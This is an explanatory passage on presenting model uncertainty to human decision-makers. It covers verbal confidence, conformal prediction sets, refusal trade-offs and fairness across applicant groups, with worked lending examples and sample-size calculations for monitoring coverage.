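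Readers' confidence varied with phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed existing responses, keeping only those in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. With these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer.

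A prediction set gives the reader alternatives. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people, 50 for each combination of task and condition. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. They received no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the three-answer and conformal sets.

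Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the comments, their accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed sets of three. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and it was also more accurate than the participants on the names. The trial supports varying the size of the set, but it didn't test sets against a single answer shown with a percentage.

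A prediction set also leaves out information that a decision may require. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not fully defined. Applicant D's set, "on time, late", would be the same whether those outcomes had probabilities of 55% and 30% or 43% and 42%. A loan officer weighing the cost of a late payment also needs the probabilities.

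A range for a predicted number, such as a house price, is most useful when the reader can compare it with a limit. If the range is $168,000 to $252,000 and the lender requires a value of at least $150,000, the whole range is acceptable. If the lender requires $200,000, it should order a valuation. None of these experiments tested ranges, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning.

Refusing to answer prevents users from relying on a doubtful answer, but it also withholds answers that would have been right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* shows that most leading models seldom refuse factual questions and make many errors as a result. Refusal makes most sense when an error would do serious harm and the user can consult another source, such as a doctor or a public register.

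### Who waits and who gets the errors

A single cut-off can treat groups very differently. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one, and a review takes five days. The table shows the large group and two possible situations for the small one.

| Group | Referred | Answered automatically | Errors among those | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 135 of 900 | 765 | 15 (2.0%) | 0.75 days |
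| Small group, model rightly unsure | 60 of 100 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 3 days |
| Small group, model overconfident | 10 of 100 | 90 | 14 (15.6%) | 0.5 days |

If the model is rightly unsure about the small group, its members wait four times as long. If the model is overconfident, they get fast answers with nearly eight times the error rate. The lender could easily miss this, because the error rate for both groups together would be only 3.4%. Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that having a model answer only the cases it is more confident about can widen the gap in accuracy between groups, even as average accuracy improves.

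Human reviewers may not make up for a model's weaknesses. In Cresswell and colleagues' photograph task, the model recognised some objects poorly, such as bandages and batteries, and people given conformal sets for these objects tended to do worse than people working alone.

The lender should therefore draw a separate risk–coverage curve for each group and report waiting times alongside error rates. More training data for the small group could reduce both problems, and a time limit on reviews would at least shorten the delay. Using a different cut-off for each group could even out the error rates, but anti-discrimination law may restrict this in lending.

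### Monitoring the system in use

For every case, the company should record the model version, the confidence or prediction set, whether it referred the case, the reviewer's decision and, later, the true outcome. If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, the company can also count how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's. It can use that count and the share of errors reviewers catch to judge whether the cut-off needs to change.

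Some outcomes will be missing unless the company looks for them. It needs to audit a random sample of the answers that the system gives without human review. Cases referred to a person can't replace that sample because they are harder than average. A bank can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can learn about such people only from their other loans or by approving a few of them at random.

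Suppose the company wants to know whether the coverage of its prediction sets has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 1.282, so the number of outcomes it needs is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 1.282\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.494 + 0.513}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 101 .$$

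The company could use the same test as for a vendor's claim and raise an alarm if 16 or more of 100 randomly chosen outcomes are misses. This gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 87% chance of detecting a fall to 80%.

Smaller drops take far more data to detect. A drop from 90% to 88% requires about 2,070 outcomes at the same error rates. Each group also needs its own sample, so if a group makes up 5% of cases, the company must collect about 2,000 outcomes overall to get 100 from that group. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 4% each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 39%. Lowering the monthly chance to 1% while keeping 90% detection raises the sample needed for the larger drop to about 147.

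A company that learns outcomes late can watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the share of cases it refers, the average size of its prediction sets or the number of missed first payments. These signs can't prove that coverage has fallen, but they can justify an audit.

After an alarm, the company should first look for a fault in the data, such as a supplier that has started reporting income in thousands of dollars. If the data are sound and the model still ranks cases well, a new threshold fitted to recent labelled cases may be enough. If the ranking has worsened, the model needs retraining or better inputs. Until the company has fixed the problem, it can send every case to a person, at a cost of 20 each. The company should also recalibrate before launching a new model, prompt or document collection.
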